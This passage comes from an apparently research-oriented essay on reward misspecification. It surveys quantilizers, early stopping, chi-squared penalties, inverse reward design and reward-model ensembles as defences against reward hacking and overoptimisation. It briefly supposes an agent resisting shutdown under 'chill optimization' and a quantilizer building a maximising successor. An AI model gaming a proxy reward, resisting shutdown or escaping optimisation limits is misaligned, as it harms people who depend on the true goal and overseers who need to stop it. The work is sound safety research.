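Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs normative assumptions, like those in Armstrong's procedure for defining U, that can't come from observation alone. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless, because people regularly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The designers might therefore need to supply only a few, and the agent could infer the rest from data. One approach trains the agent on behaviour whose goal is known, such as playing chess to win, so that it can learn how people go wrong.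 On the AI risk podcast AXRP (2020), Shah discussed a 2019 paper about learning human biases. An agent that learns from chess players must still assume that people make similar mistakes when their goal is unknown.

This partly supports each side. The critics are right that the agent can't learn the error model from behaviour unless somebody first gives it some knowledge. But that knowledge may be easier to state than a list of what people value, as with Armstrong's procedure.

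### When the model of people is slightly wrong

Even a reasonable assumption about human mistakes will not be exactly right. One common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better options more often, but not always. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(value), so the difference in value between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

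Suppose someone values exercising today at 1 more than not exercising. The agent's model predicts that they will exercise on 73 per cent of days, but they procrastinate and exercise on only 20 per cent. The agent infers a difference of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, and concludes that they would rather not exercise. If it started with equal odds on the two values, then after a hundred days with 20 workouts it considers the wrong one more than 10^26 times as probable as the true one, so hardly any doubt remains to protect the person. More data makes the agent more confident in its mistake, because it treats a systematic bias as random noise.

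Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans wrote about misspecified models in inverse reinforcement learning in 2017, and others have since asked how accurate the agent's model of the human needs to be. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) concluded that small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if an adversary chooses the biases. They also concluded that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. They checked these findings on control tasks with simulated and human data.

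The Boltzmann formula shows how both can be true. Suppose people would take some catastrophic action once in a million opportunities, which corresponds to a difference in value of 13.8, but a bias makes them take it once in a thousand. Their behaviour has changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the agent now infers a difference of 6.9. It would therefore take the action for a gain of 10, when it should refuse. The rarer the action would be without the bias, the larger the error, with no upper limit. But if people choose each of two options at least 5 per cent of the time, with or without the bias, a change of one percentage point in behaviour changes the inferred difference by at most about 0.21. The agent can therefore learn a good deal from ordinary choices, but much less about actions that people almost never take. A strong optimiser is more likely to need information about those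 rare actions.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and for relying on a technical condition, strong log-concavity, without showing that it normally holds. They also object to measuring the error by the ordinary distance between two reward functions. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand puts it far from the original without changing any choices. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are very close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

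The distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. An assumed model of people is robust to within ε if it meets three conditions. First, whenever one reward function under the assumed model predicts the same behaviour that another produces under the true model, the two functions must be within ε of each other. Second, the same bound must hold when the assumed model is correct. Third, people must never do anything the assumed model rules out.

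In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inference fails. That analysis treated two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones. Using the new distance, they conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". This is a worst-case standard, because the condition must hold for every pair of reward functions. When it fails, designers can't guarantee that errors will be small, but the inference may still work well in many cases.

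The agent can also be wrong about which options people had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this mistake, which Skalse and Abate report can be catastrophic. If a diner orders soup because the fish has run out, an agent that thinks fish was available will infer that the diner prefers soup to fish. The agent can still learn the wrong preference even if it has a perfect model of how the diner chooses, and the diner's behaviour won't reveal the error.

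## Decision rules that ask for less knowledge

If designers can't write a good error model or count on the agent to learn one, they can instead change how the agent chooses actions. Critics of the sufficiency claim often prefer this approach. The agent might guard against the worst candidate, pick at random among good actions, or stop early. Each rule still relies on some fact about the error, so the relocation objection applies here too, and the important difference is how hard that fact is to find out.

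### Guarding against the worst candidate

The most cautious rule ignores probabilities. The agent scores each action by its lowest value under any candidate utility function, then picks the action with the highest score. If U is among the candidates, the chosen action's value to people is at least its score.

The rule requires a list of candidates that includes U, all on a common scale. In the happiness and beauty example, the candidates are x and x + y. Since y can't fall below zero, x never exceeds x + y, so the agent maximises happiness alone and drives beauty to zero. If the designers first rescale each candidate so that its best feasible value is 1, the agent chooses x ≈ 3.94 and y ≈ 2.22, which gives people 93 per cent of the best possible value under either candidate.

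In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong compares the minimum rule with averaging, using his categories of ordinary goods, necessities and potential disasters. The minimum rule treats every candidate necessity as a real one, so the agent would refuse to let any of them fail even if only one in a trillion trillion mattered.

The minimum rule does worse once a candidate has already failed. Suppose the ordinary goods add up to a million, and one of 100 candidate necessities is real. In the worst case, the failed candidate is the real one, and the goods are worth nothing however many there are. An agent following the rule will therefore cut the goods from a million to one in exchange for a one in a billion chance of restoring the failed candidate. An agent that took the average would value the present state at 990,000 and refuse. Armstrong points out that the minimum rule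 can lose any amount of value this way.

Armstrong argues more broadly that anyone who prefers the minimum rule must suspect that averaging goes badly wrong somewhere. If they can say where, they can also ask how bad it would be and what people would give up to avoid it, then include the answers in the mixture. Even a theorem bounding the minimum rule's losses would help designers build a better mixture. He calls this argument "not fully proven". He also admits that he built his mixture carefully but used a crude minimum, though a better minimum would need the same information about trade-offs.

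His one practical exception is that a crude rule could be safer if people are too clever when they try to account for all their preferences. Ideally the agent would correct for this, but people may not be able to program it to correct for biases in how they estimate their own biases.

### When an opponent chooses the error

A comment on Armstrong's essay describes a case that is harder to put into a mixture. A vehicle must cross ground where an opponent has laid a known number of landmines, some of which may be duds. If the designers can predict where the mines are, even roughly, ordinary probability is enough. If they know only that the opponent wants to hit the vehicle, they must work out the opponent's best strategy and choose a path at random in the right proportions. They are then looking for the worst distribution of mines, which the commenter thinks is closer to the minimum rule than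 to averaging.

Suppose a mine is on one of two roads. It explodes 90 per cent of the time if it is on road A and 30 per cent if it is on road B. An agent that considers both positions equally likely always takes road B. An opponent who notices this puts the mine there, so the risk is 30 per cent. If the agent takes road A a quarter of the time, the risk is 22.5 per cent wherever the mine is.

No fixed belief about where the mine is gives the agent a reason to randomise. If it thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the mine is on road A, both roads carry a risk of 22.5 per cent, so a mixture is no better than always taking road B. Expected-utility maximisation can still find the right policy if the agent chooses among randomised policies and its error model includes the opponent's response to each. The designers then need to know the opponent's goals and abilities, as they would if they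 solved the game directly.

Random choice can also discourage cheating. Another commenter, writing under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, says that randomisation and mixtures of several metrics can both help, in different ways. Suppose students need five hours to learn a subject, or three hours to learn the tricks for either of two tests. If the school announces one test, learning its tricks is faster. If both tests count, the tricks take six hours and learning the subject is faster. If the school picks one test at random after the students have prepared, a student who spent three hours on one test's tricks has only a 50% chance of facing that test. The commenter had public policy in mind and argued that a safeguard only has to make cheating harder than serving the goal, but warned that this argument doesn't fully carry over to AI. A capable agent may need very little effort to learn the tricks.

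### Choosing at random among good actions

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer uses randomness even when nobody is working against the agent. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, whose goal ignores whether it causes a crash. The designers start from a base distribution of actions they trust, such as those of human traders. The agent ranks these actions by V, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by its probability in the base distribution.

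The limit on harm takes three steps to prove.

1. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that V misses, which is never negative, and let γ(a) be the probability that the base distribution picks a. The base's expected cost C is the sum of γ(a)c(a) over all actions.
2. The actions the agent keeps have a total probability of q. Rescaling them to add up to 1 multiplies each probability by 1/q, so the agent picks any action with probability at most γ(a)/q.
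3. The agent's expected cost is therefore at most C/q.

With a base cost of 0.001 and q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 0.1. It gets that high only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1 per cent. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, or why.

A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* points to Taylor's proof that, when designers know only that the base distribution's expected cost is at most C, quantilization gives the highest V for any limit on the worst-case expected cost. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the action whose base probability the agent has multiplied most. To keep the expected cost within C/q, the agent can't multiply any action's probability by more than 1/q, and it gains most by multiplying the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions by that full amount.

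The designers still have to choose q. Suppose the size of the error W averages ε over the base distribution. By the same proof, the quantilizer's expected U is at least the average V of the top fraction minus ε/q. If scores under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this lower bound equals 1 − q/2 − ε/q, which is highest at q = √(2ε).

| Average size of error ε | Best q | Guaranteed expected U |
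|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.4% | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 4.5% | 0.96 |
| 0.02 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.55 |

Underestimating the error does more harm than overestimating it. If the designers think ε is 0.001 when it is 0.02, the guarantee falls from 0.80 to 0.53. With the opposite mistake, it falls from 0.96 to 0.90.

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes using a measured limit of this kind to set how much an agent optimises. The agent has a probability distribution over utility functions, and its designers have a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on the distribution's average error in cases like those it learned from. They can get this bound by testing the distribution on examples held back from training. Theoretical bounds also exist but can be very loose. Gillen cites one that limits a digit classifier's error to about 16 per cent when the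 true error is around 1.8 per cent.

The agent then chooses the mixture of policies that does best in the worst case the bound allows. With Gillen's form of bound, this mixture isn't always a quantilizer. It sometimes leaves out the very top policies if their estimated values are too noisy.

Gillen argues that uncertainty is easier to generalise than values. People's values are complicated, but an agent could learn a simple rule such as being less certain the further a situation is from its training examples. This directly answers the relocation objection, because the agent could use such a rule to identify where V may fail without knowing how.

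His bound provides little information about situations that never occur in the training data, and people can only provide examples of outcomes they can evaluate. A quantilizer may also build a successor that maximises. Repeated choices are another weakness, because an agent that quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 1/2 can make a particular sequence of actions 1,024 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Gillen proposes that the agent choose each action conditional on the earlier ones, so that the limit applies to the whole plan.

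### Stopping before the true objective falls

An agent can also optimise V as usual but stop early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, uses geometry to work out when to stop. We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. All possible policies then form a many-sided solid, and a reward function is a direction. The further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it earns.

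An optimiser moves in V's direction until it hits a wall of the solid, then slides along the wall in the direction that raises V fastest. If the angle between U and V is below 90 degrees, U rises until the optimiser hits the first wall, but may fall after that.

Suppose the designers know that the angle between U and V is at most θ, and the path currently runs at an angle φ to V. If V has length 1, it rises by cos φ per unit of distance. In the worst case, U points a further θ away from the path, so it starts to fall when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. The agent should therefore stop once V gains less than sin θ per unit of distance. (The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality.) The stopping point has the best worst-case value of any policy along the path, as long as V's gain per unit of distance never increases, which is true of steepest ascent.

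The rule works well in the happiness and beauty example, where the feasible region has a curved edge instead of flat walls. With U = x + y and V = x, the angle is 45 degrees and sin θ is about 0.71. Starting from (3, 3), the agent raises x to 3.58 and reaches the limit on resources. Moving along the edge would then raise x by only 0.55 per unit of distance, which is less than sin θ, so the agent stops.

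| Angle the designers assume | x | y | True U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° (correct) | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 20° | 3.87 | 2.42 | 6.29 |
| 5° | 4.20 | 0.69 | 4.89 |
| 0° | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

With the correct angle, the agent stops where U peaks. Any larger angle below 90 degrees gives the same result in this example, but an angle of 5 degrees leaves people worse off than at the start, when U was 6.

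Stopping early may also give up true reward the agent could safely have gained. If U and V both have length 1 and the agent has moved a distance D from its start, the paper's bound on the agent's regret is the diameter of the solid minus D cos θ. With a diameter of 10, a distance of 6 and θ of 30 degrees, the agent's true reward could still be up to 4.8 below that of the best policy.

The experiments covered small grid worlds, trees and randomly generated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. Stopping early prevented the fall every time, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10 per cent in the random environments to 44 per cent in a grid with a cliff. When the true reward did fall, stopping early lost less if the fall was larger. The fitted trend suggests that stopping early gives a net benefit once the fall exceeds about a fifth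 of the range of possible reward, though individual cases vary widely.

The experimenters generated both rewards, so they could calculate the angle between them. Other designers would have to estimate it from how the agent learned V, or from expert judgements of the true reward. If their estimate is too low, the agent may do as badly as one that never stops. The angle also depends on every state the agent could reach, including states nobody has seen. One variant requires a better proxy and a tighter bound whenever the agent is about to stop. It eventually reaches the best policy for U if the bounds shrink to zero.

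### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy tracks the true goal under familiar behaviour. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it does so in the situations they have in mind. In one example, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But cars trained on the proxy block the on-ramps, which speeds up traffic on the motorway and leaves the drivers behind them stuck.

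They call V an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with U is r > 0 across the states and actions that some reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for V achieves less U than the reference policy.

The guarantee uses the χ² divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the reference policy's. It is calculated by dividing the probability of each state-action pair under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, averaging these ratios over what the new policy does, and subtracting 1. A quantilizer that keeps the top half of a base distribution has a divergence of 1, and one that keeps the top tenth has a divergence of 9.

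1. Measure U and V in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. V then equals rU plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with U and has variance 1 − r².
2. Moving to a new policy can change the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
3. V's gain is therefore at most r times U's gain plus that amount. Rearranging gives

gain in U ≥ (gain in V − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

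So the agent should maximise V minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a weight that depends on r. Staying with the reference policy gives a bound of zero, so the agent can always avoid reward hacking, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can improve on the reference.

The bound is cautious. If r is 0.8 and V is normally distributed, keeping the top half of actions raises V by 0.80 standard deviations and guarantees a gain in U of about 0.25. Keeping the top tenth raises V by 1.75, but the penalty is 1.8, so the bound no longer guarantees a gain in U.

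Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. The table gives the true reward in each, with traffic and glucose in thousands. The usual penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions.

| Environment | Reference policy | V with no penalty | V with usual penalty | V with χ² penalty | Trained on U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
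| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty recovers most of the possible improvement in glucose control but only about a tenth in the pandemic simulation. These are medians over five runs at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Designers who can't measure U would have trouble finding that strength, though the experimenters report that the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

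The usual penalty fails in the glucose simulation because it compares only actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost the same as the reference policy, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty also compares the states the patient ends up in.

The χ² divergence also handles the heavy-tailed rewards for which Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can fail. In their construction, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but the χ² divergence grows without limit as long as V has finite variance under the reference policy, which the definition of an r-correlated proxy already requires.

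Replacing one penalty with another still requires a judgement about the error. A commenter on Gillen's essay pointed out that almost any such penalty is the best choice for some worst-case problem, so designers have to decide which worst case to guard against.

### Watching for signs of decline

The least demanding rule is Neth's "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the agent optimise it, and stop the agent if things start to get worse. They then try to build a better proxy and repeat. They need to know whether U is rising or falling, but not by how much.

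This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement on the start, since U may fall immediately. It ensures only that people will stop once they notice the fall. Neth finds it plausible for public policy, although a failing policy may continue for legal or institutional reasons. With AI, this approach also requires an agent that lets people switch it off. He thinks building such an agent is probably easier than constructing the best proxy for every state.

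A delay in noticing can undo the benefit. In the happiness and beauty example, an agent starting at (3, 3) raises U to its peak of 6.58 at x = 3.58. If people react only after x has risen by another 0.2, U has fallen to 6.42. If they react after 0.5, U has fallen to 5.68, which is lower than at the start.

Stopping the agent would be a mistake if it was doing good while a natural disaster or somebody else's hostile actions made things worse overall. Improvements elsewhere can also hide the damage the agent is doing.

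### Are these facts easier to establish?

| Rule | What designers need to know | Guarantee | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum over candidates | A list that includes U, on a common scale | U is at least the worst-case value | U is missing, or an unlikely candidate controls the choice |
| Random choice against an opponent | The opponent's options and aims | A limit on the expected loss, whatever the opponent does | The opponent has an option nobody considered |
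| Quantilizer | The base distribution's average cost, C | Expected cost is at most C/q | The base does rare harm that nobody has seen, or the agent quantilizes many decisions separately |
| Early stopping | The largest possible angle between U and V | U doesn't fall along the path | The assumed angle is too small |
| χ² penalty | The correlation r under the reference policy | A lower limit on the gain in U | The estimate of r is too high |
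| Chill optimization | Whether U is rising or falling | People stop the agent once they see a decline | The effects are delayed, have other causes, or the agent resists |

The minimum rule and early stopping require facts about everything the agent could do, and getting those facts is also the hardest part of writing an error model. The quantilizer and the χ² penalty require facts about behaviour that people can sample and judge. These two rules are the best answer to the relocation objection, because nobody has to know how V differs from U in the outcomes that hard optimisation reaches. But they prevent the agent from doing anything that the base or reference policy never does.

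Even familiar behaviour can include rare disasters. Suppose one action in a million causes a million units of harm and the rest cause none. The average harm is 1 unit per action, but a sample of 10,000 actions has a 99 per cent chance of containing no harmful ones. Designers who concluded from such a sample that the average harm was close to zero might choose q = 0.01, at which the expected harm could be as high as 100 units.

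Demski argues for limits because designers can't measure the gap between the encoded and ideal beliefs where they have no data. A limit protects people without requiring anyone to describe that gap. For example, suppose a harmful action has a base probability of one in a million and the highest estimated value. A maximiser takes it with certainty, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it with a probability of at most one in 10,000.

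Armstrong objects that limits also make outcomes worse when V is a good guide. In about four-fifths of the early-stopping experiments, the true reward never fell, so stopping early could only lose reward. Setting a limit also implies a belief about the error, but a crude one, because a single value of q or θ can't represent how much people would give up to avoid a particular harm. If designers fear that high-scoring actions hide harm, they can include that possibility in the error model and let the agent decide when a risk is worth taking.

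In the example of the quantilizer with evenly spread scores and an average error of 0.02, the designers know the average error but not which actions have the errors. If they assume that V overrates every action equally, the agent takes the highest-scoring one. To justify the quantilizer's caution, they could instead assume that every action scoring above 0.8 is worth exactly 0.8, which also gives an average error of 0.02. So Armstrong is right that a suitable error model exists, but the designers would have to solve the worst-case problem to find it. An agent with this belief would also be indifferent among the top fifth of actions, so it could still take the highest-scoring one every time.

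Designers can combine the two approaches. Gillen's agent has a distribution over utility functions and a limit on optimisation, and the limit loosens as evidence for the distribution improves. The agent would need very high certainty about people's values before it could optimise hard. Gillen expects this to restrict what the agent can do until methods of learning values get much better, and he concedes that people will be tempted to bypass the limit.

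## Experiments with explicit reward uncertainty

Most experiments on uncertain rewards combine an error model with a cautious decision rule. The agent estimates how far its proxy might be wrong about each action and lowers the scores of the actions it is less sure about. These experiments can test whether this agent does better on the true objective than one that treats its proxy as correct. They can also test whether the agent's uncertainty is higher where the proxy is wrong, which is what the two sides disagree about.

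### A stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Inverse Reward Design*. Designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers are more likely to choose a proxy the higher the true value of the behaviour it produces in the training environment.

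In their model, a robot's route ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, and its reward is w·φ(ξ), the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. If w̃ holds the proxy's weights, w* the true weights and M̃ is the training environment, then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ(ξ)]).

E averages over the routes that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃, and β measures how good the designers are at choosing proxies. Bayes's rule turns this likelihood into a belief about w*.

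Suppose the designers can write a proxy that penalises grass or one that ignores it. If people dislike grass, the first produces behaviour worth 5 in training and the second produces behaviour worth 3. If people don't mind grass, the values are 4 and 5 respectively. With β = 1, the designers would write the penalty 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 27 per cent in the second. A robot that starts from even odds and receives the penalty should be 77 per cent confident that people dislike grass.

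Now suppose the training environment contains no lava. The true weight on lava then doesn't affect any of these numbers, so the robot's belief about that weight stays as wide as its prior, even if the proxy gives lava a weight of zero. The robot doubts the proxy's weight on lava because nobody tested the proxy in an environment with lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland, where the robot should reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but at test time one gave lava the same reading as grass and the other gave it the same reading as the target.

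Two harder versions gave the robot no lava feature. Instead, it saw 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one version, the designers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. In the other, they trained a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target and attached rewards to the labels.

The experimenters counted how often the robot entered lava. A robot that took the proxy literally entered it more often than one that used inverse reward design, which reliably avoided lava in the simple versions. Inverse reward design did about as well with the raw numbers, but every method did much worse with the classifier. The classifier labelled lava squares as something familiar before the robot evaluated them.

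This is one of the better replies to the relocation objection. The designers supplied a record of where they had tested the proxy, which is much easier to get than a description of its errors. They didn't list lava as a danger or guess how bad it was. But the robot also needed features that could tell lava apart from other terrain, and a prior that included weights close to the true ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would represent the true one well. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), likewise assumes that the robot has a prior over true rewards and can feasibly update it.

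### Why the robot also needed caution

The robot was very uncertain about the reward for lava, but this wasn't enough to keep it out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is the same as maximising the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probability, which discards the uncertainty.

For example, let the lava weight be −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, and let crossing one lava square save two steps worth 1 each. The average weight is zero, so the robot's expected gain from crossing is 2, and it drives through. This is the same effect as in Armstrong's symmetric error, where uncertainty doesn't change the agent's choice.

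Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample several weight vectors from its belief and plan for the worst of them. In the example, the worst case for crossing is −8, so the robot goes round. But it would also go round a square of gold if it had never seen gold before. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designers.

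Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to every action's features doesn't affect which action a robot chooses if it maximises expected reward, but it can if the robot plans for the worst case. If the designers describe the world so that one action's features are all zero, that action scores zero under every weight vector. The robot will then pick another action only if that other action scores higher under all of them. Of the reference points the experimenters tried, the average features from training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map.

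The robot also did much better when it took the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole route. A limited sample of weight vectors might not include one that penalized every dangerous terrain.

A robot could also avoid lava without a cautious decision rule. If the three possible lava weights were −10, 0 and 1, their average would be −3, so a robot that maximised expected reward would avoid it. A defender of the sufficiency claim can say that the designers should have encoded the fact that unfamiliar terrain is more often harmful than helpful, as Armstrong did for the objects in his grid. The experiment doesn't test this, because its robot relied on the cautious rule.

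### Measuring overoptimisation against a gold reward

Lavaland's designers knew the true reward because they defined it, but nobody has a formula for the true value of a language model's answers. Gao and colleagues therefore used a gold reward model as a stand-in and tracked its score as the policy (the model that produces the answers) moved away from its starting point.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original, a simple curve describes the gold score under reinforcement learning:

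R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it has risen by βd. The whole gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times. In one set of experiments, with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 data points, Gao and colleagues found that α could stay the same for reward models of all sizes while β changed smoothly. This let them predict where the gold score would peak. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the same curve fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

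More preference data raises the peak gold score, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tests best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As the number of comparisons used to train the proxy increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. On that curve, achieving the same gain again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits almost as well and would require 150 million. Such slow gains explain the interest in proxies that can signal when not to trust them.

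### Penalising disagreement

The usual way to get such a signal is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) proposed combining the models' scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose ten reward models rate two answers. Eight give the first answer 1 and two give it −1, while all ten give the second answer 0.5.

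| Answer | Average | Lowest score | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, disputed | 0.6 | −1 | 0.28 |
| Second, agreed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging favours the disputed answer, while the other two rules, which are more cautious, favour the agreed one. In early work, Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules reduced reward hacking.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show in a theoretical paper that all three rules come from one formula. If r is the uncertain reward, the cautious value of an answer is

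−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

The formula approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks toward zero. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty. For other distributions, the variance penalty can be too harsh. With β = 0.1, the formula gives the disputed answer −0.84, while the variance penalty gives it −2.6, which is below all ten models' scores.

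They derive the formula by imagining an adversary who can make the agent's belief more pessimistic but is penalised for each change. Treating reward as evidence that an answer is the best one reverses the signs and gives μ + σ²/(2β) for a normal distribution, so more uncertainty makes an answer more attractive. Uncertainty by itself therefore doesn't make the agent careful, and an agent that maximises expected reward would use μ alone.

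This limits what experiments with penalties can show about the sufficiency claim, since the penalty goes beyond expected-utility maximisation. But the ensemble's average isn't an ideal belief. In the earlier example of the familiar and the strange action, an agent with correct beliefs and no aversion to risk marked down the strange action's score more heavily because high true values were rare. A variance penalty may be a rough version of that correction. Whether it acts as a correction or as risk aversion, the penalty helps only if the ensemble's members disagree more where their average is wrong.

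### Errors that every judge shares

In a larger test, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning with ensembles whose models also differed in the seed for pretraining, the much longer first stage of training. The ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better, and both kinds did better than single reward models. But some kinds of reward hacking survived because every model in the ensemble made similar mistakes.

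Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose J judges each have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their average score has variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the judges' scores differ only because of errors that vary from answer to answer, their expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. The table gives both for five judges with σ² = 1.

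| Correlation between judges' errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The two columns add up to 1, so the ensemble that looks most certain has the largest remaining error. Adding judges helps little, because at a correlation of 0.5 the variance of the average's error can't fall below 0.5 however many there are. Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the winner's score overstates its quality when a model picks the best of K answers. For light-tailed errors with no constant bias, the bound is √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the average's error if the errors are normal. At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of judges choosing among 1,024 answers therefore has the same bound as one judge choosing among 32.

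No calculation on the scores can reveal a shared error. The proof takes two steps.

1. Each judge's score is the answer's quality plus that judge's error. Choose any function h of the answers that averages zero, add it to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error.
2. Every score stays the same, and so does every disagreement, but the true quality and the shared error are different.

For instance, if five judges all give a long, confident answer a score of 2, its quality may be 2, or it may be 0 with all five overrating such answers by 2. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information about quality or an assumption about the errors. For ensembles, both sides can accept this form of the relocation objection. Disagreement can locate errors that differ between judges, but someone has to find shared errors another way.

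Afrin and Shihab also tested real judges on grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, where exact answers show which responses are correct. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models chose among them under several rules. On 120 test problems, the plain average chose a correct answer 10.0 per cent of the time, the best single judge 7.5 per cent, and the disagreement penalty 10.8 per cent, which is one problem more than the plain average. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7 per cent, because the model often wrote no correct answer.

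Five judges did better than one by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Most of the gain in this test thus came from averaging and very little from knowing where the judges disagreed. In a related test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who found that a language reward model's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

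These results come from one task and one weak model, so they don't show that penalties never help. But they fit the theory, since four judges with an effective size of 1.5 have an average error correlation of about 0.56.

### Penalising unusual answers

An agent can also estimate its uncertainty from how unusual an answer is, without using other judges. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those in its training data, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward.

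They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write up to 512 candidate answers to each question, and the public reward model OASST to rate them. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training questions, so the other two tests, on harder maths problems (MATH-500) and other kinds of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), were under distribution shift. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best number of candidates and then at 512.

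| What selects the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

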